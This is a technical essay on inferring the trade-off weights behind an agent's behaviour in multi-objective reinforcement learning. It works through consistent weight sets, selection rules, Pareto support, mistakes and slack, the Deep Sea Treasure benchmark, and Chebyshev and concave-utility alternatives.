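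With more than two objectives, an edge no longer determines the weights uniquely. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves that when the weights on p objectives sum to 1, the weights that fit a point form a (p − 1)-dimensional region exactly when the point is a corner of the front. With three objectives, the weights that fit a corner form a two-dimensional patch, and those that fit an edge form a line segment. Only a point inside a facet, a flat face of the front, has a unique weighting. These unique weightings are the corners of the patches, and *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) shows that they match the facets one to one.

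The volume of the consistent set can mislead an observer who uses it to measure uncertainty. Brown and Niekum point out that if the agent takes two different optimal actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation and the volume drops to zero. An algorithm that stops when the volume is small would then stop immediately, even though with three objectives an equation such as w1 = w2 still leaves the weight on the third objective open.

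An observer should rarely expect to find an agent on an edge. Lu and colleagues show that almost all weights make a corner optimal. Only weights at exactly right angles to an edge or facet make the policies along it optimal, and the slightest change in the weights makes a corner best. An agent that seems to be on an edge may have made a mistake. Suppose an agent with a rate of 3 follows P2 but slips and takes a1 once in a hundred visits to s0. An observer who assumed perfect optimality would conclude that its rate was exactly 1.

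*Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which the inferred weights are precise but backwards. People trade off two costs and want both to be low. The available options form a triangle, and the sensible choices lie along two of its sides. Different people choose different points on those sides. An analyst who treats the choices as noisy versions of one decision and averages them gets a point inside the triangle, which is optimal only if both weights are zero. Moving the average to the nearest boundary puts it in the middle of the third side. Exactly one direction of weights fits there, and it implies that people want both costs to be high.

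### When the observer sees only some states

So far the observer has known what the agent does in every state, but a recording may cover only some states. If the agent starts in s0, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it stays there throughout a five-step recording. Suppose it does, and takes a0 every time. Both P2 and P3 fit this recording, so the exchange rate is at least 1 and has no upper limit.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the same effect on a small grid of white and grey cells. The full policy shows that the agent dislikes stepping on either colour, and dislikes grey enough to avoid it when starting from the top right. A single demonstration from a different starting cell is also consistent with the agent disliking both colours equally. A demonstration from the top right would have been as informative as the full policy.

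A state the agent never visits adds no inequality of its own. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a reward fits exactly when it makes the agent's actions optimal in the states the agent visits. The evidence about why the agent avoids a state comes from the choices that kept it away.

Unvisited states can still affect the calculation, because an action the agent rejected might have led to one. That action's value depends on what the agent would have done next, which nobody saw. Amin and Singh deal with this by keeping a reward if at least one way of filling in the missing actions makes the whole policy optimal. In the five-step recording, filling in a0 for s1 gives rates from 1 to 5 and filling in a1 gives rates of 5 or more, so every rate from 1 upwards is kept. An observer who filled in only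 a0, perhaps because the software uses it as the default, would wrongly rule out every rate above 5.

### Rules that pick a single answer

An algorithm that reports a single set of weights needs a rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell's rule measures the margin by which the agent's action beats the best alternative in each state. It maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The penalty encourages a simple reward that is zero in most states. Each reward has an upper limit, since doubling all the rewards would otherwise double the margins.

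We can apply the same rule to the weights for P2, with each weight limited to at most 1. The margins are −4 w1 + 4 w2 in s0 and 5 w1 − w2 in s1, which add up to w1 + 3 w2. After the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

(1 − λ) w1 + (3 − λ) w2

The highest value must be at a corner of the allowed region, so the candidates are (1, 1), (0.2, 1) and (0, 0). They score 4 − 2λ, 3.2 − 1.2λ and 0. If λ is below 1, the rule gives (1, 1), which is an exchange rate of 1. If λ is between 1 and about 2.67, it gives (0.2, 1), which is an exchange rate of 5. Above that, it sets both weights to zero. The penalty λ is a setting in the software, but changing it from 0.5 to 2 moves the answer from one end of the consistent set to the other.

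Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty automatically, by setting it just below the level at which the answer becomes zero. For P2 this would always give a rate of 5, even if the agent's true rate was 1.1. That level also depends on the units. If the observer measures objective 2 in units ten times larger and keeps the same limit on the weights, any penalty above about 0.36 gives zero.

The rule also picks extreme weights for the other policies. When the penalty is small, it gives P1 weights of (1, 0), as if the agent did not care about objective 2, although the agent might value a unit of each objective almost equally. It gives P3 weights of (0, 1), as if the agent did not care about objective 1.

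Other rules avoid the extremes. Komanduru and Honorio propose a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a clear gap on both sides, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A version for weights would find the weights with the smallest total for which every observed choice scores at least 1 point more than its alternative. For P2, the weights are (0.3125, 0.5625), a rate of 1.8.

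The centre of the consistent set depends on how the observer writes the weights down, so it isn't a neutral choice. The rates for P2 run from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. If we express the trade-off the other way round, as units of objective 2 per unit of objective 1, the range is 0.2 to 1 and the midpoint is 0.6, which is a rate of about 1.67. If we make the weights sum to 1 and describe them by w1 alone, as *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) does, w1 runs from 1/6 to 1/2 and the midpoint of 1/3 gives a rate of 2.

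| Rule applied to P2 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Largest total margin, λ = 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest total margin, λ = 2 | 5 |
| Support vector machine | 1.8 |
| Midpoint of the exchange rate | 3 |
| Midpoint of the inverse rate | 1.67 |
| Midpoint of weights that sum to 1 | 2 |

All six answers come from the same behaviour and explain it equally well.

A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer assigns a probability to each possible set of weights, called a prior. If the agent is perfectly optimal and never faces a tie, watching it only rules out the weights that don't fit, and the relative probabilities of the rest stay the same. Suppose all rates from 0 to 10 are equally likely under the prior. After seeing P2, the observer thinks there is a 25% chance that the rate is below 2. If instead all values of w1 between 0 and 1 are equally likely under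 the prior, the chance is 50%.

Both of these priors make some policies more likely than others before the observer has any data. The first assigns P1 a probability of 10% and P3 a probability of 50%, while the second assigns them 50% and about 17%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual uniform prior over unrestricted rewards can do the same.

They correct this by adjusting the set of rewards so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share. They then take the centre of the part that fits the observed policy. Up to scale and shift, this centre is the made-up reward that only restates the policy, with 1 for the agent's action in each visited state and 0 for any other. Lazzati and Metelli use this reward to choose a policy for a new environment, and in their simulations that policy tends to repeat the agent's actions. In one case they reversed the controls of a grid, so that the action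 for left moved the agent right. The resulting policy still tended to repeat the original actions, whereas an agent trying to reach a particular square would have taken the opposite ones.

The margin rule's measured performance depends on the test. On a 16 × 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues used it to recover a reward whose cosine similarity with the true one was 0.85, where 1 means identical up to scale. The two rewards had the same optimal actions in 94% of the states. Amin and Singh instead measured the largest error in any one state. In their 10 × 10 grids, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried the rule on 100 random mazes with a range of penalties, and even the best combination had an average error of more than 5.

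Choosing a single answer by any of these rules therefore means making an assumption about the agent, though it may be a reasonable one. For example, an observer who has studied many similar agents could use what those agents have in common as a prior. The evidence for the answer is then the earlier studies, and a report should say so.

### Reporting a range

A report on an agent that follows P2 could give its exchange rate as between 1 and 5 units of objective 1 per unit of objective 2, assuming the agent always acts optimally. It should also list the choices that set the limits, here a0 in s0 and a0 in s1, so that a reader who doubts one of those observations can see what happens without it. If the recording of s1 were faulty, for instance, the upper limit would disappear but the lower limit would stay at 1.

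With more objectives, the observer can fix w1 at 1 and use linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear inequalities. One calculation finds the smallest w2 that fits the policy and another finds the largest, and the observer repeats both for each remaining weight. If a weight has no largest value, the behaviour sets no upper limit on the exchange rate between that objective and the first.

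Reporting a separate range for each weight ratio can make the set of consistent weightings look bigger than it is. Suppose the only inequality is w2 + w3 ≤ 4 × w1. Then w2/w1 and w3/w1 can each be anything from 0 to 4, but they can't both be 4. Publishing the inequalities along with the ranges lets readers check any combination.

If a decision depends on the weights, the observer can look for the exchange rate at which the decision would change. Suppose the agent that followed P2 now has to choose between P1 and P3. P1 scores 12.5 + 2r at an exchange rate of r, and P3 scores 4 + 8.5r, so they tie when r is about 1.31. The margin rule with a penalty of 0.5 gives a rate of 1 and predicts P1. The other five rules in the table predict P3. An observer who kept the whole range would report that the agent will choose P1 if its rate is between 1 and 1.31 and P3 if it is between 1.31 and 5.

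## Testing whether any fixed weights explain the behaviour

In the two-state problem, some range of exchange rates fits each of P1, P2 and P3, but no rate fits P4, which takes a1 in both states and earns (10, 2.5). It pays a price of 5 in s1 but refuses a price of 1 in s0. Comparing P4's total return with those of the other policies also gives a contradiction:

| Alternative | Return | Rates at which P4 scores at least as high |
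|---|---|---|
| P1 | (12.5, 2) | 5 or more |
| P2 | (6.5, 8) | 7/11 (about 0.64) or less |
| P3 | (4, 8.5) | 1 or less |

But P4 isn't obviously a bad policy, since no other deterministic policy dominates it. So an observer who finds that no weights fit still has to work out why. The agent may be wasting something, or it may have fewer options than the observer thinks. It may combine its objectives in some way other than a weighted sum, or it may have made a few mistakes while following a policy that some weights do explain.

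### Supported and unsupported points

On a plot of the policies' return vectors, points with equal weighted scores lie on a line. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it moves towards higher scores. Changing the weights tilts the line, and a point is supported if the line touches it last at some tilt.

P4 is unsupported because it lies below the edge from P1 to P2. The two objectives add up to 14.5 everywhere on that edge, but only 12.5 at P4. P1 has a higher weighted sum than P4 at every rate below 5, and P2 does at every rate above 7/11, so at least one of them beats P4 at any rate. A designer who uses linear scalarisation will therefore never get P4, whatever weights they try.

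The policy that beats P4 depends on the rate, so this doesn't yet show that P4 is wasteful. But if the agent can mix policies, a single mixture does at least as well as P4 on both objectives. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for a language model's possible responses to a prompt. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a mixture of supported options, and an opponent picks weights that make the mixture score as badly as possible relative to the unsupported option. If the opponent has to go first, the player can always reply with a supported option that scores at least as high as the unsupported one. By the minimax theorem, the order of play makes no difference in such a game, so some mixture must score at least as high under every weighting, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each count only one objective.

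For P4, one such mixture is P1 with probability 7/12 and P2 with probability 5/12. It earns (10, 4.5), which matches P4 on objective 1 and exceeds it by 2 units on objective 2.

### Must an efficient agent have one exchange rate?

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a version of the well-known argument that an agent must act as if it had a single exchange rate unless it wastes resources. In its example, Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and wants to save as many lives as possible. His options include a dialysis machine that saves 3 lives for $100,000 and a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives by moving the money. So unless he is wasting money, some price per life must explain his choices. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and his choices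 may only narrow it to a range, as P2's do.

The same reasoning applies to P4. In s1, the agent gives up 2.5 units of objective 1 to gain 0.5 units of objective 2. These are discounted totals, so they are smaller than the rewards at each step. If the agent stopped making this trade, it would be following P1, with a return of (12.5, 2). It could then give up the 2.5 units in s0, where each unit given up gains one unit of objective 2, and end up with (10, 4.5).

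This only works if the agent can give up exactly 2.5 units in s0. Always taking a0 there gives up 6 units, which leaves the agent with P2's return of (6.5, 8), worse than P4 on objective 1. If the agent has to give up all 6 units or none, it can't use the units it saved to improve on both objectives. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly limits its conclusion about Robert's price to options that are "small enough or granular enough". Robert can't afford an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though $2,000 per life is excellent value.

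Some inconsistent trades are wasteful even when nothing can be divided. In another example from the same essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have been better off not trading. Alice sells as many oranges as she bought, so her loss doesn't depend on whether she could have traded half an orange. P4's two choices involve different amounts, 2.5 units in s1 and 6 in s0, so they don't cancel in this way.

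An agent can mix actions in a state by randomising, for example by taking a0 on 5/12 of its visits to s0. It can also mix them without randomising if it remembers what it has done. Suppose the agent starts in s0, takes a1 on its first step, and takes a0 in both states from then on. It earns (5, 1) at once and a discounted (5.5, 3) later, for a total of (10.5, 4), which beats P4 on both objectives. So P4 is an exception to the argument only if the agent must take the same action every time it visits a state.

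*There are no coherence theorems* objects to the argument for a different reason. It argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem comes close, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. The essay calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can avoid dominated strategies by never picking anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

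The result about mixtures survives this objection because it depends on the returns available, not on what the agent wants. If the agent can mix policies and no mixture dominates the one it follows, some weights fit. But the objection does affect what those weights mean. Suppose an agent always takes a0 in s1 but switches between a0 and a1 in s0. The only rate that fits is 1. If the reward on objective 1 for a1 in s0 rose from 5 to 5.1, an agent with that rate would always take a1. An agent with a gap might keep switching, in which case the rate of 1 would fit its past behaviour but predict its next choice badly.

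An agent can also miss gains without being open to exploitation. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives an example with peppers and mushrooms. Trading one mushroom for a pepper, and then the pepper for two mushrooms, would leave an agent one mushroom better off, so an agent that refuses the first trade should accept the second. An agent that refuses both misses this gain, but it keeps everything it has, so nobody can drain its resources. One of the speakers adds that some efficient systems pass up gains like this. Showing that an agent is hard to exploit is therefore not enough to show that it has a single exchange rate.

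### What randomising achieves

An agent can reach the average of the returns of P1 and P2 by tossing a coin at the start and then following one of them throughout. A stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state, can also reach this average, though this is less obvious. Lu and colleagues describe a belief, more than a decade old, that stationary policies give irregularly shaped sets of returns. This belief was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums miss much of the Pareto front.

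Lu and colleagues prove that the set of achievable return vectors is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They show that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, even negative ones, small changes to its action probabilities can move its return vector in any direction. If the set had a dent, a policy at the bottom of it would not be optimal for any weights, so small changes could move its return vector out of the set. No policy can have a return vector outside the set, so the set has no dents.

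They also give a second proof, which uses a result from the 1980s about how often an agent takes each action. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. These numbers must satisfy

Σₐ d(s, a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where the sum on the right covers every state s′ and action a′. The equation says that every visit to s is either the start or the result of an earlier step. It contains no products of unknowns, so if two policies satisfy it, the average of their numbers does too. The return on each objective is the sum of d(s, a) times the reward for a in s, so it averages in the same way.

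In the two-state problem, starting from s0, the discounted visits add up to 1.5 in s0 and 0.5 in s1. In s0, P1 always takes a1 and P2 always takes a0. Averaging their discounted visits gives 0.75 for each action in s0, so the stationary policy takes each action there half the time. It earns (9.5, 5), halfway between the returns of P1 and P2.

The older belief may have lasted because, as Lu and colleagues point out, most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies. Such algorithms find only the corners of the front, so their results have large gaps, even though a randomising agent could reach every point in between.

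Any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal. Lu and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some non-negative weights, not all zero.

Finding that only weights with a zero fit doesn't show that an agent is efficient. If two policies earn (5, 1) and (5, 3), both are optimal for weights of (1, 0), although the second dominates the first. But excluding zero weights can rule out an efficient agent. Suppose the achievable returns fill a circle. The highest point is Pareto-optimal, but the line touching the circle there is horizontal, so only weights of (0, 1) fit. This can't happen in an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the set of returns has flat sides and every Pareto-optimal point is optimal for some strictly positive weights.

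The starting state also matters. From s1, P4 earns (10, 3.5) and P2 earns (15.5, 4), so P2 dominates P4 there, though it doesn't from s0. No stationary policy, even a randomised one, improves on P4 from both starting states. Lu and colleagues explain that discounting causes such conflicts because it makes earlier rewards count more, and the starting state affects which rewards come early. They also show that the conflict disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, if the agent keeps returning to every state. An observer who calls an agent wasteful should therefore say where it starts, although no rate fits P4 from either state.

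### Where dents remain

Lu and colleagues' result requires an agent that is free to choose any action probabilities. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies when the agent has to act deterministically. Designers often prefer deterministic policies because they are safer, easier to interpret or easier to hold someone accountable for, as *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) notes. Memory can make more returns achievable, but according to the same paper, the Pareto front can still be non-convex.

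A lack of information can also limit which policies an agent can use. Suppose an agent has to make two choices in a row without being able to tell them apart, so it goes left with the same probability p each time. It earns (1, 0) for going left twice, (0, 1) for going right twice and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is (p², (1 − p)²), which is (0.25, 0.25) when p = 0.5. Raising p helps objective 1 and hurts objective 2, so every value of p is Pareto-optimal within this class of policies. But for any weights, (0.25, 0.25) scores lower than at least one of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no weights make p = 0.5 the best choice. Randomising doesn't help because the agent can't coordinate its two choices.

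A restriction on the agent can also explain behaviour that no fixed weights seem to fit. If the agent in the two-state problem couldn't distinguish s0 from s1, it would have to act the same way in both, so its only deterministic options would be P2 and P4. P4 would be better at any exchange rate up to 7/11. An observer who saw the agent follow P4 and wrongly assumed that it could tell the states apart would conclude that no exchange rate fitted.

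The third source of dents is a fixed set of options. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe a language model with three possible responses to a prompt, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49) on two rewards. The balanced response is Pareto-optimal, but no weights that sum to 1 make it the best choice, because its weighted score is always 0.49 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more. Choosing between the other two by coin toss would average (0.5, 0.5), but a user who reads only one response would still get an unbalanced one.

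Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call a response "supported" only if it is the single best response for some weights, which is stricter than the line picture. A response scoring (0.5, 0.5) would tie with the other two at equal weights, so the line would touch it, but it would be unsupported under their definition. Counts of supported points from different papers may not be comparable if the papers treat ties differently.

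### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test problem in which most of the Pareto front lies in a concave region. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a grid of 10 by 11 squares, 60 of them accessible. A submarine starts in the top-left corner, moves one square at a time and loses 1 point on the time objective for each step. The episode ends when it reaches a treasure, and more distant treasures are worth more.

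Vamplew and colleagues introduced the problem with ten treasures, worth between 1 and 124. Let objective 1 be treasure and objective 2 be time, so that the exchange rate is the amount of treasure the agent would give up to save one step. Without discounting, each choice of treasure sets these limits on the rate:

| Treasure | Fewest steps | Rate must be at least | Rate must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
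| 1 | 1 | 6.83 | no limit |
| 2 | 3 | 7.63 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.64 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 9.92 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.55 | 1 |
| 16 | 9 | 10.8 | 1.88 |
| 24 | 13 | 26 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 14 | 14.8 | 3.77 |
| 74 | 17 | 25 | 4.56 |
| 124 | 19 | 0 | 6.83 |

For example, an agent that takes the treasure worth 50 could have gained another 74 by travelling 5 more steps. Saving a step must therefore be worth at least 74/5 = 14.8 to it. But it could also have saved 13 steps by taking the treasure worth 1, giving up 49 in treasure, so saving a step must be worth at most 49/13 ≈ 3.77.

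All ten treasures are Pareto-optimal for an agent that has to act deterministically, but only the nearest and the furthest are supported. No weights fit an agent that chooses one of the other eight, and a very wide range fits one that chooses the nearest or the furthest. For example, an agent that doesn't care about time chooses the furthest treasure, worth 124, and so does one that would give up 6.8 units of treasure to save a step.

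Shah and Jeewa (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, choosing the weights and seeing which treasures a learning algorithm found. They tried 11 weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all on the other in steps of 0.1. They trained the algorithm for 400,000 steps under each weighting, with a discount factor of 0.9, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. They compared linear scalarisation with Chebyshev scalarisation, which penalises the largest weighted distance from an ideal return, and with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once without weights.

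| Method | Treasures found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Full set of treasures | 10 | 801.84 |

With linear scalarisation, the algorithm found the treasures worth 1 and 124, as the geometry predicts. These two remain the only supported points under discounting, which reduces the 124 to 18.6 and the 19 steps to 8.6, and so lowers the rate at which the agent switches between the two treasures from 6.83 to 2.30. Trying a thousand weightings instead of 11 would not have found a third treasure. The geometry is enough to explain the results for linear weights on this problem, without the bias towards certain regions that Shah and Jeewa suggest scalarisation may have.

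The one treasure that Pareto Q-learning missed, worth 24, isn't on the discounted Pareto front. Its discounted value is 6.78, which is less than the 6.89 for the treasure worth 16, and it takes four more steps to reach. The algorithm therefore found every treasure that was still Pareto-optimal after discounting.

Hypervolume measures the area between the solutions found and a poor reference point. Linear scalarisation found only two treasures but reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so a high hypervolume doesn't show that weighted sums can reach most of the front. Weighted sums are not always worse than the alternatives, though. Shah and Jeewa's second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown front. Linear scalarisation reached a hypervolume of 71.38 there, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation.

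The results also depend on the treasure values, which Cassimon and colleagues say differ between publications. One later version changed them to remove the dent. Anyone who reports recovering weights from Deep Sea Treasure needs to specify which values they used.

If the submarine makes many trips, it can avoid the dent by randomising. Taking the 1 on half the trips and the 124 on the other half gives an average of 62.5 units of treasure in 10 steps, which is better than always taking the 50 in 14 steps. Choosing the 50 is therefore wasteful for a user who cares about the average over many runs, but it may not be for one who cares about the result of a single run, a distinction made by Cassimon and colleagues. Someone who makes one trip and needs at least 50 has good reason not to randomise.

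### Telling a misfit from a mistake

Real agents make mistakes, so a test that allows none will often find that no weights fit. The usual remedy is to allow some slack in the inequalities and find the smallest amount that lets some weights fit. That means finding the smallest ε for which some non-negative weights that sum to 1 satisfy

w1 V1(π) + w2 V2(π) ≥ w1 V1(π′) + w2 V2(π′) − ε for every available policy π′

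The requirement that the weights sum to 1 is essential. Chan and Lee (2017) show in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* that without a rule of this kind, an exact method sets all the weights to zero when a decision isn't Pareto-optimal. A program that doesn't check for this could then report a perfect fit for P4.

For P4, the smallest ε is 1, with both weights at 0.5. When the agent can mix policies, this is the largest amount by which a mixture could improve both objectives at once, here from (10, 2.5) to (11, 3.5). If we fix w1 at 1 instead, the slack is 2 units of objective 1, because the weights are twice as large.

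An agent that means to follow P2 but takes a1 by mistake on 1% of its visits to each state earns (6.535, 7.945). An exact test rejects this agent, just as it rejects P4, because taking both actions in s0 requires a rate of 1 and taking both in s1 requires a rate of 5. But this agent needs only 0.02 units of objective 1 as slack, a hundredth of what P4 needs.

The smallest slack is useful for detecting a misfit, but it is a poor guide to the exchange rate. The table shows which exchange rates fit the careless agent as the observer allows more slack, measured in units of objective 1.

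| Slack allowed | Rates that fit |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.02 | None |
| 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.13 | 0.98 to 3 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 to 5 |
| 1 | 0.84 to 6.4 |

If the agent's true rate is 3, its mistakes lose it 0.13. An observer who minimised the slack would report a rate of 1 and rule out the correct answer. A better method is to estimate how careless the agent is from other evidence, then keep every rate that fits with that much slack. One possible source is choices where one option is worse on both objectives. No positive weights justify picking that option, so the observer can count these mistakes without knowing the agent's exchange rate.

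The way the observer measures slack also affects the result. Here are three reasonable measures for P4:

| What the observer minimises | Best rate | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in total return | 1 | 2 units of objective 1 |
| Largest shortfall from any single choice | 1.8 | 3.2 units of objective 1 |
| Shortfall as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies | 0 | 29% |

At a rate of 1, P4 ties with P3 for the lowest score of any available policy. At a rate of 0, P4 loses more in absolute terms but looks better because P3 does so badly. All three measures show a large misfit, and none of the three rates is a good estimate of what the agent wants.

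Dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst policies can make a serious misfit look trivial. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent that chooses the treasure worth 50 falls short by at least 39.8 units of treasure, a minimum reached when the penalty is 6.83 units per step. The original problem ends after 1,000 steps, so the worst policy is to wander until then, which loses more than 6,800 units at that rate. The shortfall is then only 0.6% of the gap. A comparison with other sensible policies would be more informative.

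Chan and Lee give an example in which the seemingly minor choice of which weight to fix at 1 reverses the result. A decision-maker wants to keep two costs low and chooses an option with costs of (13.25, 9.65), which isn't Pareto-optimal. With the first weight fixed at 1, an existing method that minimises the errors in the optimality conditions gives weights of (1, 0), which implies that the person cares only about the first cost. Fixing the second weight at 1 instead gives (0, 1), which implies that they care only about the second.

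Chan and Lee instead infer the weights from a Pareto-optimal option that improves all the costs by the same amount or by the same proportion. For P4, adding the same amount to both objectives gives (11, 3.5), and multiplying both by the same factor gives (11.6, 2.9). Both points are on the edge between P1 and P2, so both give a rate of 1. Chan and Lee tested the approach on radiation treatment plans for prostate cancer. Their weights produced plans that kept the clinical quality of the originals, while methods that ignored the original balance could produce plans that broke clinical criteria. This is evidence that the weights are useful for planning, but it doesn't show that P4's agent has a rate of 1, because the method assumes that the agent's existing balance reflects what it wants.

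A small slack doesn't prove that the agent uses a weighted sum either. The response that scores (0.49, 0.49) needs a slack of only 0.01 at equal weights. Choosing it could be a near miss by a model that values both rewards equally, or it could reflect a preference for balanced responses. A model with that preference would choose it every time, even if the score fell to (0.4, 0.4). Repeating the choice with different scores would help separate the two explanations, because a model that used equal weights would be less likely to make the mistake as the slack it required grew.

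When several agents share the same preferences, their combined mistakes can help identify those preferences. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best policy. They write these limits as linear constraints and keep every reward that satisfies all of them. Adding an agent can only narrow this set. They prove that the set can come close to the set of rewards that fit an optimal agent even if none of the observed agents is nearly optimal, as long as their behaviour is varied enough to rule out other rewards.

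Suppose two agents in the two-state problem have the same exchange rate. One follows P1 and falls short of the best policy by at most 0.6 units of objective 1, so the rate is at most 1.1. The other follows P3 and falls short by at most 2 units, so the rate is at least 1. The rate is therefore between 1 and 1.1, where P2 is the best policy (tied with P1 at exactly 1), although neither agent follows it.

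The method depends on the limits being right. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits don't exclude the true reward, and they fix the scale of the rewards because the meaning of a limit depends on it. If the observer had been too optimistic and set the second agent's limit at 1 unit instead of 2, the rate would have to be at least 3. No rate would then fit both agents, even though a rate of 1.05 explains them both.

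## Describing behaviour that no fixed weights explain

No weights fit P4, but an agent that follows it may still be balancing the two objectives by some consistent rule. Several rules can explain P4 if the agent can choose only among the four deterministic policies. If it can randomise, some mixtures of P1 and P2 beat P4's return of (10, 2.5) on both objectives, and none of the rules below would pick P4.

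### The largest shortfall from an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarisation compares each policy with an ideal point (z1, z2). The agent chooses the policy for which the larger of these two numbers is smallest:

w1 × (z1 − V1) and w2 × (z2 − V2)

Qiu and colleagues build the ideal point from the highest available return on each objective, plus a small constant. Leaving out the constant, the ideal point in the two-state problem is (12.5, 8.5), and P4 falls short of it by 2.5 and 6. The weighted shortfalls are equal when w2/w1 = 2.5/6, or about 0.42. With w1 set to 1, P4 then has the smallest maximum:

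| Policy | Weighted shortfall on objective 1 | Weighted shortfall on objective 2 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| P2 | 6 | 0.21 | 6 |
| P3 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| P4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

P4 is the best choice at any weight ratio from about 0.38 to 1, even when the weighted shortfalls aren't equal. But the agent might be aiming for (15, 10) instead. P4's shortfalls would then be 5 and 7.5, the weighted shortfalls would be equal at a ratio of 0.67, and P4 would be the best choice at ratios from about 0.63 to 1.13. Because P4 fits both ideal points, Chebyshev weights mean little unless the observer also reports the ideal point.

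The ratio is not an exchange rate either, because when the weighted shortfalls are equal, any loss on objective 2 raises their maximum, and no gain on objective 1 can offset that.

A good fit is also weak evidence that the agent uses this rule. Qiu and colleagues prove that Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even among deterministic policies. If the ideal point is above every available return and each weight is 1 divided by the observed policy's shortfall on that objective, both weighted shortfalls equal 1. A rival policy can then do better only by being closer to the ideal on both objectives, which means dominating the observed policy. An observer who already knows that a policy is undominated therefore learns nothing new by finding Chebyshev weights for it.

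The rule makes some predictions that a weighted sum doesn't. Suppose the agent has a ratio of 0.4 and takes its ideal point from the available policies. It prefers P4, with a maximum of 2.5, to P1, with 2.6. If P3 becomes unavailable, the ideal point drops to (12.5, 8) and P1's maximum falls to 2.4, so the agent switches to P1. Losing an option it wasn't using would never make an agent with fixed weights switch.

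Chebyshev weights can also be more precise than linear ones if the agent randomises. Every mixture of P1 and P2 has a linear exchange rate of 1, but the Chebyshev ratio depends on the mixture. With an ideal point of (12.5, 8.5), the ratio is 0.3 for the mixture that earns (11, 3.5) and 0.86 for the one that earns (9.5, 5).

### Exchange rates that change along the front

The agent might instead have a smooth utility function u(V1, V2) that rises with both returns. Its local exchange rate is

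(∂u/∂V2) / (∂u/∂V1)

which is how much of objective 1 it would give up per unit of objective 2 for a very small trade. For a weighted sum this is w2/w1 everywhere. For u = V1 × V2 it is V1/V2, so the agent values objective 2 more highly when it has little of it.

If the Pareto front is smooth, the slope at the agent's chosen point equals this local rate, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving along the front. For example, on the quarter circle V1² + V2² = 100, an agent at (8, 6) has a local rate of 0.75, and an agent at (6, 8) has a local rate of 1.33. An observer who sees an agent choose (8, 6) can't infer from that choice what rate the same agent would have at (6, 8).

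In the two-state problem, an agent that maximises V1 × V2 and can randomise chooses (7.25, 7.25), on the edge between P1 and P2. It always takes a0 in s1, and takes a0 on 87.5% of its visits to s0. Its local rate is 1. A fixed rate of 1 is consistent with this choice, but it makes every mixture on the edge equally good, while the agent strictly prefers this one. No other reward based on the current state and action explains that preference, because any reward that makes both actions optimal in s0 makes all mixtures of them optimal.

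*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) studies a broad class of such agents, whose utility is a concave function of how often they take each action in each state. The gradient of the utility at the agent's behaviour acts as a reward, and the behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour scores higher under that reward. But the gradient changes when the behaviour does, and in general no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the utility.

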